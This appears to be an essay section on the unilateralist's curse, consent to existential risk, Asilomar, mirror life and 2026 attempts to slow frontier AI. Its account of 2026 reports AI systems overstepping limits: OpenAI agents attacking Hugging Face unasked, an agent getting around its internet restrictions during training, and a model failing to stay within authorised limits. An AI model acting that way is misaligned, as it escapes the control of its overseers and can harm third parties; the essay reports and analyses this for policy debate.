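The principle could silence people who are right when everyone around them is wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* contends that the historical record doesn't support the principle, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear whether following it would have made history go better.

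They reply that people may remember lone dissenters mostly when things turned out well. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public, many of whom would have wanted to know what he knew. The second reply shows that the result depends heavily on who gets a vote. It also suggests a difference between whistleblowing and most dangerous releases. A researcher who reveals that her company is hiding a failed safety test lets more people judge what the company is doing, whereas if she posts the design of a pathogen, she decides for everyone that it should be public.

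Even a good track record of dissent can't show that acting alone is safe when the risk is existential, because nobody would be left to report a failure.

### When one party can block a good project

The curse also applies when any one party can block a good action. If five governments must all approve a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty will fail 41% of the time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto of this kind, and they sometimes defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good.

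Some safety rules deliberately let one party stop everybody. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that an AI developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers be told and pause too. This would stop the most optimistic developer from carrying on alone. But if five developers' tests each independently gave a false alarm 10% of the time, there would be a 41% chance of a needless pause. That risk might be acceptable if a second round of tests could end the pause in a few weeks, but it would be much too high if nobody could end it.

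### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A vote among the people able to build something leaves out almost everyone it could hurt. It also leaves out people who could have built it but decided long ago that it was a bad idea. For example, after Joseph Redmon gave up computer vision, he would have had no vote on surveillance software, but the people who stayed in the field would have. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it.

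A researcher usually understands her own work best, but nobody chose her to take risks on their behalf. A company can afford better tests than she can, but it profits from deciding the risk is acceptable. An elected government has a better claim to speak for its citizens and can make companies obey. In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Fortune (2026). But Americans can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Kenyans. An international body could represent nearly everyone, though many of its members would be governments that don't consult their own people, and a veto could stop it from acting.

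The argument from consent is that nobody may gamble with another person's life without permission, however good the odds. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge signed a statement that "everyone must have a say" in how society responds to global risks. The usual reply is that no large technology, including cars, coal power stations and the internet, has ever had the consent of everyone it affected. People with incurable diseases also haven't consented to a delay in developing technology that might help them.

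This reply shows that requiring unanimous consent is unreasonable, but it doesn't show that consent is unimportant. Manufacturers put lead in petrol for decades without asking the people who breathed it, which is a poor precedent. People could also object to earlier technologies after they had arrived. Voters got speed limits, seat belts and eventually unleaded petrol, so they had some control over the risks, though late. Extinction would leave nobody to object, which makes the argument from consent stronger for existential risks than for ordinary ones.

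Majority approval, which Olle Haggstrom wants before anyone launches superintelligence, is a more realistic standard. A 2025 open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites American polls in which 67% of people thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slowed development. These polls suggest that AI companies lack public approval for their current speed, at least in the United States, but they don't measure how much risk people would accept in return for a cure for cancer.

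### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes drawn a line together. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on this recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

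Under the guidelines, scientists were to conduct riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Regulators later relaxed many of the restrictions as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared.

At Asilomar, experts still made the decision about a risk to everyone. The public got more of a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and a panel of residents spent months studying them. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. So ordinary people can examine a technical risk before they accept it, although a microbe that escaped from Harvard could have spread to people outside the city, who had no say in the council's decision.

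### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might be unable to fight it off. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

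In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They also published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. They didn't object to individual mirror molecules, which could be used in longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

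The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British government science advisers noted that its reversed molecules might also make infecting ordinary cells harder, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news. But testing a mirror bacterium in the open could itself cause the disaster. The research organisation RAND concluded that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards, according to a summary of its report in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

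Scientists are now close to agreement that creating mirror life is a bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone agrees". Governments have moved more slowly. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September, according to kz24.news. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described the policy discussions as "emerging". It puts the creation of mirror life ten to 30 years away, which gives governments time to make rules but little pressure to hurry.

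Ireland also writes that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. Some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, and prevention would fail if even one laboratory thought the danger exaggerated and built one. It is also unclear how far short of a living cell researchers should stop. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, would help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium.

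### What made agreement possible

Both groups of scientists had advantages that AI developers mostly lack.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mirror life | The most advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cross the line | A small number of specialised laboratories | Nobody yet | A handful of companies, with others months behind |
| Where the line is | Particular kinds of experiment | A mirror cell that can live and reproduce | No agreed measure of how fast or how capable is too much |
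| What restraint costs | A delay of some months | Little, because mirror molecules are still allowed | Huge revenues, and perhaps earlier cures |

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, because few companies can train the most capable models. It is furthest from meeting the second, because AI systems improve gradually, whereas a mirror cell either reproduces or doesn't. Any limit on capability will look arbitrary to a company whose model is just above it.

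Restraint in developing AI would hurt some groups more than others. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies would lose little, since they haven't learned to use the AI they already have. It cites research in which generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. This is a good point about office software, but it doesn't apply to patients waiting for a new treatment or to AI companies, which would have to tell their investors that growth will be slower.

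### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem behind the letter: a company that slows down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, even if all the companies would prefer to slow down together.

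Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators should work inside each leading company with access like an employee's.
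2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now expects that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not help if a system escaped its developer's control before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

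Some critics distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and argues that the industry shouldn't police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that only rich companies could afford to comply with the rules. It also reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but his interests are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose and pay the evaluators. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to reducing that risk.

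Companies have stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

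So a company can pause for a few weeks, even in a race. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved, and by late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Short pauses like these depend on a warning arriving before the catastrophe. They also set a company back much less than the year or two that Amodei wants, and Anthropic itself no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead.

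### Opposition from Washington and Beijing

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei called for both coordination and tighter controls on exports to China. The American and Chinese governments did agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

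Trump assumes that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States might lose only part of its lead. These estimates are rough and would be less reassuring if the slowdown lasted long enough for Chinese laboratories to stop depending on American work.

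The elections in November made legislation more likely, but the president can still veto it. Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. One possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. AI has lacked clear boundaries like this one, although companies could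 still argue about which models count as powerful. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar thought this was far too little, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced some form of the same arrangement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that neither company is giving evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, a company that slowed down would find it hard to check that its rivals had done the same.

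Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant company and country. If he would, he and the people who want a ban disagree mostly about whether anyone could enforce one. Otherwise, even a perfectly reliable agreement with China would not change his mind.
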